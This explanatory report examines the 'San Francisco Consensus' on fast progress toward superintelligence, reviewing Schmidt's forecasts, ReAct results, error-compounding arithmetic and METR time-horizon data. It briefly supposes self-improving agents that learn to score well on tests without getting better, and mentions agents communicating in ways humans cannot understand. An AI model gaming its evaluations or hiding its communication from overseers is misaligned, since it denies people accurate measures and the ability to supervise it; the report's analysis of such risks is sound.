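# The San Francisco Consensus on rapid AI progress: the evidence for it and the influence of the community that holds it

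## What do frontier AI researchers expect, and why is it called the San Francisco Consensus?

The San Francisco Consensus is the belief that language models, reasoning methods and software agents will combine within a few years to produce superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The belief is common among people who build the most capable AI systems. Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and now invests in technology and advises governments on it, named it. He usually presents it as other people's view, though he shares much of it. He thinks superintelligence will take longer to arrive than they expect, and has said more than once that the consensus may be wrong.

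The name started as a kind of inside joke, according to Sadki's *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, an account of a talk Schmidt gave in Paris in July 2025. The joke was about geography. In a March 2026 transcript from The Singju Post, Schmidt explains that everyone in San Francisco holds this view, then corrects himself: "everyone I know, anyway". His December 2025 essay, *The San Francisco Consensus*, treats the name more seriously, comparing the consensus with the Keynesian consensus in economics after the Second World War and the later free-market Washington Consensus. He argues that each of those mixed observable truth with ideological commitment.

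Other observers describe much the same mood as Schmidt, whose evidence comes from acquaintances rather than a survey. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a blogger on innovation, reproduces 2025 forecasts by the heads of three leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put "powerful AI" two to three years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought a system with all human cognitive abilities was probably three to five years off, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was confident that his company knew how to build one. In September 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith introduced Naam's (2026) sceptical essay *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* and called belief in a sudden takeoff widespread among AI researchers and founders. A month later, Pariser (2026), who had attended a Berkeley gathering of laboratory staff, researchers and activists, reported in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that timelines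 there (forecasts of when major AI milestones will arrive) felt "uncomfortably short".

### The terms

A language model is a neural network that picks up general knowledge and skills by learning to predict text. ChatGPT runs on one. The frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A reasoning model is a language model trained further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. After this training, it works through a problem in many written steps before answering. Schmidt told his Paris audience to watch o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, going "forward and backward" over a problem.

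An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools, processing the results and choosing its next action. Schmidt gives the example of a man who wants to build a house in California. One agent finds the land, another works out the rules, and a third handles the design and picks the contractor. He said that most of what businesses and governments do is a similar series of tasks.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI, but Schmidt has not defined it consistently. He has described it as an intelligence greater than that of all humans together. In Paris he instead offered the test of whether a machine can prove something we know to be true with a proof that nobody, not even all of us together, can understand. A system could pass that test without meeting the first definition, since it could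 write such proofs in one area of mathematics and still be very bad at running a hospital.

The step that is supposed to lead from one to the other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better. Schmidt's illustration, from March 2026, begins with a company that employs a thousand excellent AI researchers. The company then switches on an agent that can also do AI research. It can run as many copies as its electricity allows, perhaps a million, and none of them needs housing or a salary. Developers can also measure progress clearly by checking whether a new model scores better on their tests. In Schmidt's account, AI progress, already fast, then accelerates, and the machines learn faster than we can because they don't share our biological limits. He called this "essentially a superintelligence moment".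 He was describing what people in San Francisco believe, and in the same conversation he said that none of it was happening yet.

### What Schmidt has said, and when

Schmidt described an early version of the idea, without the name, in Noema's May 2024 interview *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*. This version also had three parts. The first was the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which Schmidt expected to become infinite. That would let people use a model's answer as the start of the next question, and he foresaw thousand-step recipes for problems in medicine and materials within five years. The second part was agents, and the third was "text to action", in which someone describes a program and the machine writes it. Schmidt mentioned reasoning as something that long context windows would make possible, but not as a separate part. OpenAI released its first reasoning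 model late in 2024, and by the Paris talk Schmidt's three parts were language, agents and reasoning.

Between those two statements, Schmidt spoke at a technology policy conference in Washington in April 2025. RealClearBooks' *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026) describes him telling 600 people about a consensus that expected AGI able to extend its own capabilities without human input. A transcript titled *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, which seems to come from the same remarks, describes superintelligence following "just based on scaling", that is, from building bigger models with more computing power.

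The December essay, published in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), lists opinions, whereas the earlier lists were of technologies. Schmidt writes that most leaders of AI development believe in scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as they get larger), short timelines, and unprecedented benefits to humanity. At Harvard that same month, he again described language, agents and reasoning combining to produce recursive self-improvement, as quoted in The Sociable's *'I Hope AI Becomes a Religion Because I Benefit'*.

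The sources for autumn 2026 are less reliable. *Why are tech oligarchs silently prepping for ‘AI apocalypse’?* (Hohmann) summarises an interview Schmidt gave to the investment company Blackstone, but the newsletter is mostly about elites preparing for catastrophe, and its paraphrase deserves little weight. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a post on X from late November in which Schmidt supposedly says of recursive self-improvement, "It's occurring now, this month." The post breaks off mid-sentence and does not name the occasion.

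Each span of years in the table starts in the month Schmidt spoke. If he gave his own forecast for the same milestone, it appears after his name.

| Date and source | What combines | Milestone | Time allowed | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Noema | Long context windows, agents, text to action | A "new world" of capable agents | Schmidt: 3 to 4 years, at most 5 | 2027 to 2028, at latest May 2029 |
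| April 2025, RealClearBooks | None named | AGI | 3 to 5 years | April 2028 to April 2030 |
| April 2025, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* | Scaling, planning, self-improvement | Superintelligence | Within 6 years | By April 2031 |
| July 2025, Sadki | Language, agents, reasoning | "The entire world will change" | 2 to 6 years, average 3; Schmidt: about 6 | July 2027 to July 2031, average July 2028; Schmidt: about July 2031 |
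| Late 2025, public conversation | "Compounding" effects | Superintelligence | 3 to 4 years; Schmidt: longer | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| December 2025, essay, in Wladawsky-Berger | Scaling laws | Superintelligence | 2 to 5 years | December 2027 to December 2030 |
| December 2025, The Sociable | Language, agents, reasoning | Recursive self-improvement | 2 years; Schmidt: 4 | December 2027; Schmidt: December 2029 |
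| March 2026, The Singju Post | Agents, reasoning, self-improvement | Superintelligence | 2 to 3 years | March 2028 to March 2029 |
| October 2026, Hohmann (weak) | Self-improvement | Superintelligence | Within 2 years | By October 2028 |
| November 2026, Mark (weak) | None named | Recursive self-improvement | Under way | November 2026 |

In Schmidt's reports of when San Francisco expects superintelligence, the earliest date has barely moved from around 2028, while the latest date has moved closer overall. The latest date went from April 2031 to late 2029, back out to December 2030, then in to March 2029, and to October 2028 if Hohmann's paraphrase is right. People have long mocked AI as a technology that is always the same number of years away, but these dates haven't slipped by a year every year, as that pattern would require.

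His own forecasts are less clear. In May 2024 he expected the new world of agents within five years, by 2029. Fourteen months later in Paris, he allowed about six years for the transformation, until 2031, according to RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, the organiser's summary of the talk. His date slipped by two years if both forecasts describe the same milestone, but they may well not, since the first was about agents that work together and the second about the whole world changing. Also in Paris, he said superintelligence would come "within a decade", a much looser limit than the six years he had attributed to San Francisco three months earlier.

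The forecasts in the table refer to four different milestones (AGI, superintelligence, self-improvement and a changed world), so a speaker who moves between them can seem to shorten or lengthen a forecast without changing his mind. The figures are also Schmidt's impression of what his friends think, given on stage. His change from "two to five years" in December to "two to three" in March might reflect new evidence or a different audience. The earliest forecast date is the middle of 2027, so it is too soon to judge his accuracy on these forecasts.

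The November quotation would matter most if it were reliably sourced. In March, after a week reviewing work on recursive self-improvement, Schmidt reported that scientists did not agree on how to do it. He said laboratory tests showed it working only in limited demonstrations. By his standard, real self-improvement would mean that someone could tell a machine to start, learn everything, discover things and report back, and he said, "That query doesn't work yet." If he did say in November that it was happening that month, he had reversed himself in eight months. He would also have placed it a year earlier than the date he gave at Harvard as San Francisco's expectation, and three years earlier than his own. A better-attested interview with Axios from the same month doesn't settle the question. TechRadar's report on it, *'Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'*, says Schmidt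 looked forward to scientists working alongside ever more capable agents, but gives no date for self-improvement.

The quotation could also be genuine but mean less than it seems to. In October 2026 Sundar Pichai, the current chief executive of Google, told an interviewer that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement. In the same interview, which Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* summarises, he said that loops of self-improvement already run alongside human researchers in various parts of model development. Two people describing the same laboratory could therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening now or is far off, depending on whether they count loops that still involve people.

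### Schmidt's reservations

"I call it a consensus because it's true that we agree", Schmidt said in Paris, but he added that agreement did not make the consensus true. In the essay he repeats the point and cites a precedent from the 2000s, when many people in Silicon Valley, himself included, were far too optimistic about what the internet would do to society. Disinformation and a mental health crisis followed. He also concedes that some leading thinkers don't see today's language models as a plausible route to AGI.

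His own estimates are about twice as long as San Francisco's. At Harvard he cited the San Francisco estimate of two years and said "I double that to four years". In Paris he gave six years against their average of three. This looks more like a rule of thumb for discounting engineers' excitement than a separate forecast, and he himself called four years "really soon". His caution is also not that of an outsider. He told the March audience that he had started a data centre company with friends, and joked at Harvard that he would benefit if AI became a religion.

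The belief is also regional. Schmidt writes in the essay that Europeans tend to be more sceptical about both AI's effects on society and the speed of progress, while China has been less absorbed by AGI and more interested in putting AI to practical use. In March he added that Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and aim to surround customers with AI on nearby devices, whereas American companies concentrate on AGI and superintelligence in large central data centres. He also said that export limits on chips constrain the Chinese companies. Their choices therefore may not mean that they disagree with the forecast, though they do show that capable engineers with similar technology can organise their work around other goals.

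### Four claims to test

The essay's promise of great benefits can be set aside when asking whether the forecast is right, because superintelligence could arrive on schedule and be a disaster. Schmidt himself told the Washington audience about an "eye of the needle" that humanity must pass through without killing everybody. What remains of the belief comes apart into four claims about how AI develops:

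1. Language models, reasoning and agents strengthen one another, so that together they achieve more than the sum of separate advances.
2. AI has progressed faster since developers combined them.
3. The gains reach most of the work that people do.
4. AI will then speed up its own development.

Each of these can be wrong even if others are right. For example, the three methods might reinforce one another, but progress might continue only at its old pace if the gains from making models larger were running out at the same time.

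Schmidt's favourite evidence is weakest on whether the gains reach most work, because nearly all of it comes from programming. He tells of a young programmer at a startup who writes a description of what he wants and a test that the result must pass, starts the machine at seven in the evening, and goes to bed. It finishes at four in the morning. Schmidt reckoned that the same job would once have taken him ten Google programmers and six months. But he added a condition: "If you can define the evaluation function", which here is the programmer's test. A teacher or a diplomat would have trouble writing such a test for a day's work.

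Schmidt puts AI research last in his order of events, but in his own illustration it could come earlier. The million agents need only tests on which a better model scores higher, and AI research has plenty of those, so AI might speed up its own development well before it was much use to the teacher. This would work only if higher scores meant better models. If the agents mostly learned to do well on the tests, the scores on the chart would rise just as steeply, but the next generation of agents would be no better at research.

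## How are language models, reasoning and agents supposed to strengthen one another?

A language model on its own has broad knowledge but answers in one go, without checking. Reasoning lets it check its answers, but only against what it already knows. An agent can test an idea against the world, by running a program or searching the web, but it soon goes wrong if it can't plan. In the usual account, each method makes up for a weakness in the others, and together they form a cycle.

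### The cycle

The model is first pretrained to predict text, which teaches it facts, programming languages and a rough sense of what people usually do next in a given situation. Reinforcement learning depends on this, because learning by trial and error needs at least some of the trials to succeed. A program that typed characters at random would never fix a bug in a web server, so it would have no rewards to learn from. A pretrained model might fix the bug once in fifty attempts, which is enough for reinforcement learning to work with.

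Older ways of building agents lacked this head start. According to Shunyu Yao's slides, *Language Agents*, they required millions of lines of handwritten rules or millions of rounds of training, and neither kind generalized well to new tasks. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, similarly argues on theoretical grounds that an intermediate stage of training should narrow the model's options to a compact set of useful actions, so that reinforcement learning can choose among them quickly.

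The reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, which are training signals a program can compute, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. Nobody has to write down how to plan or backtrack. Attempts in which the model checks its arithmetic or abandons a failing approach end in the right answer more often, so training strengthens those habits too. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, AI companies spent a growing share of their training budgets on the stages after pretraining during 2024, and reinforcement learning helped produce the new agents that began to appear in the second half of that year.

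Next, developers put the model in a harness, software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop so it can act on the results of earlier steps. If a coding agent runs its program and gets an error message, the harness adds that message to the text the model works from, and the model can try something else. A model that only reasons gets no such correction, so it can invent a fact and rely on it through many later steps.

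Successful runs then become training examples for the next model, which succeeds more often from the start and can learn from harder problems. This loop is more modest than automated AI research, because people still choose the tasks and write the checks on the results.

### An early test of the combination

If reasoning and acting strengthen each other, reasoning should help more when the model can also act. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose first author is the Yao of the slides, ran the comparison needed to test this. An ordinary agent chooses each action from a set A, given a context that contains everything it has seen and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the context and so affects what the model does next. Yao and colleagues note that because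 L is unlimited, learning to choose from it takes "strong language priors", which come from pretraining.

They tested the idea on PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, without training it further. The prompt contained a few worked examples, and the model could search Wikipedia with a deliberately crude tool. Answering HotpotQA questions requires facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and the task in FEVER is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

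| Method | HotpotQA, % exactly right | FEVER, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reasoning nor acting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Both (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |

On HotpotQA, reasoning raised the score by 0.7 points without the search tool and by 1.7 points with it. On FEVER, it lowered the score by 0.8 points without the tool and raised it by 2.0 with it. Both differences fit the theory, but they are small enough that chance might explain them. On HotpotQA, the combination of reasoning and search also did worse than the plain model.

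The researchers also read 200 of the HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could also search. But with search, reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47%, partly because the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Searches that found nothing useful caused another 23%. The best scores (35.1 on HotpotQA and 64.6 on FEVER) came from switching between ReAct and a majority vote over many reasoning-only answers.

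Training made a clearer difference. With smaller versions of PaLM, of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct prompts gave the worst results of the four methods. After Yao and colleagues trained these models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four, and the 8-billion model beat every prompted version of the 62-billion one. This was a small version of the cycle's last stage, with the same main flaw. Of the correct ReAct answers that the researchers read, 6% relied on invented facts or reasoning, so keeping every run with a correct answer means training the next model on some bad reasoning.

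ReAct's most impressive results came from simulated tasks. It beat agents trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, rather than to the mixing of thought and action. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, were enough to reduce performance. This weakens the evidence from ReAct's simulated tasks, but it concerns models that learn the method from a prompt, and developers now train models to reason and use tools.

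### From techniques to a forecast

ReAct was one of many cheap additions to language models that researchers tried in those years. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared these additions by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C and given the addition performs as well as one trained with compute C′ without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

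Most of the additions studied were worth more than 5, and some more than 20. Any extra training they needed usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools was worth over 20 on tests of facts and mathematics. Asking a model to think step by step was worth over 9 on many tests, but made it ten times as expensive to run. An agent built on search and self-correction was worth over 10 on a programming test, but cost about 80 times as much to run.

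Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from results in other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. Many of their figures are lower bounds, and they had little confidence in any single one. They also didn't know how far the gains would add up when developers combined several methods, and the San Francisco Consensus depends on that combined effect. Their table includes one example of a combination. On mathematics tests, the gain from training on carefully cleaned scientific text was over 67, and adding a majority vote over many answers raised it to over 2,000. On other science tests, the gain was about 5 without the vote and over 6 with it. Three of those four figures are lower bounds, so we can't calculate from them how much the vote added in either subject.

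In 2024 the idea turned from a set of techniques into a forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the word "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it time to think, tools and a longer memory. He counted these as a source of progress alongside computing power and better algorithms. That July, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The scale assumes that reasoning leads to agency and agency to invention, but it is only a classification and includes no measurements. Aschenbrenner also made his case by argument, without an experiment.

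*2024 letter* (2024), by a member of the team behind Mariner, a Google DeepMind agent that operates a web browser, gives a different version. It says that if gains from bigger pretraining runs are flagging, "a distinct new capability will pick up the slack". In this version, the methods take over from one another more than they strengthen one another, so the overall pace can stay the same when one method slows. That is enough to support a forecast of steady progress, but not one of a sudden leap.

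Yao's 2025 essay, *The Second Half*, is the most confident statement of the combination. Yao claims that a single recipe now handles software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, work with a mouse and keyboard, and long answers to questions. He writes that most researchers would have laughed at this a year earlier. The ingredients are massive pretraining on language, scale in data and computing power, and the idea of reasoning and acting. He concedes that these may sound like buzzwords heard daily in San Francisco. He explains the recipe through the three parts of reinforcement learning, which are the algorithm, the environment in which the agent acts, and the priors, or what the agent knows before it starts. For a long time researchers worked mostly on the algorithm, and pretraining on language then gave them the priors. Yao helped to invent one of the ingredients, so he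 had good reason to think well of it, and in the essay he interprets other people's results rather than reporting a new test.

By 2026 the argument had extended to groups of agents. Benjamin Bratton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika made the case for societies in which many AI systems work together. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, who hold senior posts at Google, had already argued in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* that advances in AI should change how people think about intelligence. Schmidt told Noema in 2024 that "your agent, my agent, her agent and his agent" would eventually combine to solve new problems. He also wanted people to shut such agents down once they communicated in ways that humans could not understand. Neither he nor the advocates of agent societies worked out how much better a group would perform than a single agent. That depends partly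 on how often an agent makes mistakes and whether its copies make the same ones.

### Why small gains in reliability go a long way

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

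For p close to 1, this is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the task length, and cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the length by ten.

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

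An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the tasks the agent can complete from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its main argument that short tests can hide fast progress. To keep doubling the length of its tasks from one step to 32, an agent needs step accuracies of about 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, so each doubling requires a smaller improvement than the last.

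The right-hand column is less encouraging. To get one of Schmidt's thousand-step recipes right half the time, an agent could make only about one error in 1,400 steps. To get it right 99 times in 100, which seems the more relevant standard for a drug, it could make only about one in 100,000.

The derivation also leaves out how much computing power it takes to lower the error rate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving one kind of model error takes a million times as much computing power. That error may not be the same as the error per step. If it were, each doubling of task length would also take a million times as much computing power, and bigger models alone could not make the consensus forecast come true. The improvement would have to come from something that needs less computing power, such as reasoning or the harness.

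### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task by the minutes a skilled human would need for it. He uses results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR's headline measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Ord proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need (a constant hazard rate), just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The time horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a one-hour time horizon would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

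Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is nearer a quarter, but Ord judged it close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/690. Horizons at the time were doubling every seven months. At that rate, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. If the doubling time were shorter, this delay would shrink in proportion.

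Human results did not fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so at a constant rate they should have succeeded about 6% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

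In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about AI agents and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve. The curve's shape parameter, k, is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, below 1 if it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. The fitted values were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent with a falling hazard rate does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Ord pointed out that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty.

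But an agent's chance of failure per minute can appear to fall over time even if it is constant within each task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent and the other half had a half-life of 1,000 minutes, the agent would succeed on 75% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of hundred-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 75% at ten minutes would give only about 5% at a hundred, so the agent would seem to become more reliable as it worked. This happens because many runs on hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly runs on easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

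Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual time-horizon curves cannot rule out a hazard rate that rises within a task, however precise the measurements. Repeated runs can help show whether the rate changes. If it is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a ten-minute task twice in a row as to pass an equally hard twenty-minute task once. The agent should be more likely to pass the single longer run if the rate falls within a task, and more likely to pass both short runs if it rises.

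When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In the first of METR's two data releases, all five frontier models seemed to have rising rates. In the later release, that result disappeared when the analysis kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing and dropped those whose times it had estimated. A rising rate might also mean only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint that depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Still, it weakens the case for Ord's revision and leaves the direction of the hazard rate open.

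### What happens when a simple task gets longer

A controlled experiment can answer a question that METR's mixture of tasks leaves open, at least for one kind of task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out a known procedure.

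All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model tested this way, with 32 billion parameters, had fewer than half of its runs correct by the fifteenth turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that share would have taken 69 steps to fall to half. The models' accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on, so the derivation's assumption of a constant p did not hold.

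To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every past answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. When they planted errors in the record, accuracy fell further, and more errors made it fall more. Models trained to continue text in the most likely way seem to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. In very large models, length alone barely reduced accuracy, but errors in the record still did.

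Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, by contrast, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right rather than imitate the earlier text. The models also worked out each turn without referring to their old answers. This is better evidence for the San Francisco Consensus than ReAct's scores, because it shows reasoning removing a specific fault that would cripple an agent on a long job.

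The researchers then gave models many words in one turn and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not get past six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. GPT-5's list was about 18 times as long as Gemini's, but if errors were independent, their accuracies per step would be about 99.99% and 99.81%, a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point.

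These models are from 2025, and adding numbers is very different from most work. A model could also, in principle, learn to add a list all at once instead of step by step, though a second version of the test using matrix multiplication, which is harder to shortcut, gave similar results. Sinha and colleagues consider success on such tasks necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. From other researchers' records of failed agents, they also estimated that a similar build-up of errors featured in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. Those estimates depend on judgements about which step went wrong, but they suggest that the effect also occurs outside arithmetic.

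### Repairs, shared mistakes and missing ideas

Most real mistakes don't end the task. A programmer who breaks something sees a test fail and fixes the code. If an agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors, a fraction e(1 − r) of its steps do lasting damage, and the 50% length becomes roughly 0.693 / (e(1 − r)) steps. For an agent that makes an error on one step in a hundred, repairing nine errors in ten raises the 50% length from about 69 steps to about 693.

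The formula also makes the idea of mutual strengthening precise. Better pretraining lowers e, while reasoning and a harness that reports errors raise r, and the two effects multiply. Halving either the errors or the share of them that goes unrepaired doubles the length, and halving both quadruples it.

It does assume that repairs cause no damage. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn, some did better at first but ran out of room for text, and others made new arithmetic errors while checking. Repairs also depend on some signal that something has gone wrong. Faulty code often gives that signal by crashing, but a false sentence in a legal memo produces no error message.

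Societies of agents might catch errors that a single agent misses, provided their members make different mistakes. If three copies of a model are each wrong on 1% of steps, and their mistakes are independent, deciding each step by majority vote reduces the error rate to about 0.03%. The task length at which they succeed half the time then rises from 69 steps for one copy to about 2,300 for the group. If the copies always make the same mistakes, voting adds nothing. In the running-sum experiment, voting among many answers from one model improved results only marginally, much less than using the same amount of text for step-by-step reasoning. That was a crude test with a small model, and agents that divide up the work or criticise one another might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate a group's ability by multiplying the number of copies by the ability of one.

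Repeated runs on the same METR task also tend to have the same outcome. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A 50% time horizon therefore often reflects a mixture of tasks that an agent nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails, rather than an even chance of success on each one.

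Some of those consistent failures probably have little to do with slips. If a proof requires an idea that the model never produces, p for that step is zero, and the model can't finish the proof however reliable its other steps are. If the model produces the idea once in a thousand attempts on average, a thousand independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. If a program can recognise the correct proof, training on it may make the model more likely to produce the idea again. Without an automatic check, someone would have to read through the thousand proofs to find a correct one.

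## Has progress sped up since the three were combined?

Progress has probably sped up, though the cause is harder to establish. The two measures that cover the most models are METR's time horizons and an index of many benchmarks kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that at some point in 2024 the best systems began to improve about 40% faster on time horizons and 90% faster on the index. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September, but developers changed several other things in the same months, so reasoning models may not be the only cause. By the summer of 2026, METR's tasks had also become too easy for the best models.

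### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that takes a skilled newcomer two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would be quicker. It also warns against reading the time horizon as the time an agent can work unattended, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

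METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the two horizons are far apart when the curve is flat (a small β).

Because the horizon depends on the whole curve, it can seem inconsistent with the raw results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The essay *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model's failure on every two-to-four-hour task, which lowered the curve. It also notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for 2025 models.

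### From minutes to a working day

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-measured 14 models. The first five values below come from that release.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
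| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | About 17 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

How fast the horizon doubles depends on where the trend line starts.

| Data since | Doubling time, older suite | Doubling time, newer suite | Growth per year, newer suite |
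|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time shortens on both suites as the starting date gets later, as it should if progress sped up. But changing the tasks also cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because two versions of GPT-4 scored lower on the new suite and GPT-5 scored higher. People who expect a rapid takeoff would most like to extrapolate the 89-day figure, which comes from the shortest period of data. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, gives a doubling time of 129 days for METR's data from 2023 to April 2026, so several newer models had barely changed the longer trend.

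### The suite runs out

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. The first five rows of the table predate the correction, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes it.

A follow-up post, METR (2026), tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Using only the tasks METR has kept private reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Adjusting for errors in the human times reduced it by 25% to 40%, though with great uncertainty.

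None of this undermines the long trend. Cutting a horizon by 40% removes about three-quarters of a doubling, or two or three months of progress at recent rates. But a reduction of that size makes it nearly impossible to tell whether progress sped up again during 2026, because a speedup would also make a difference of only a few months.
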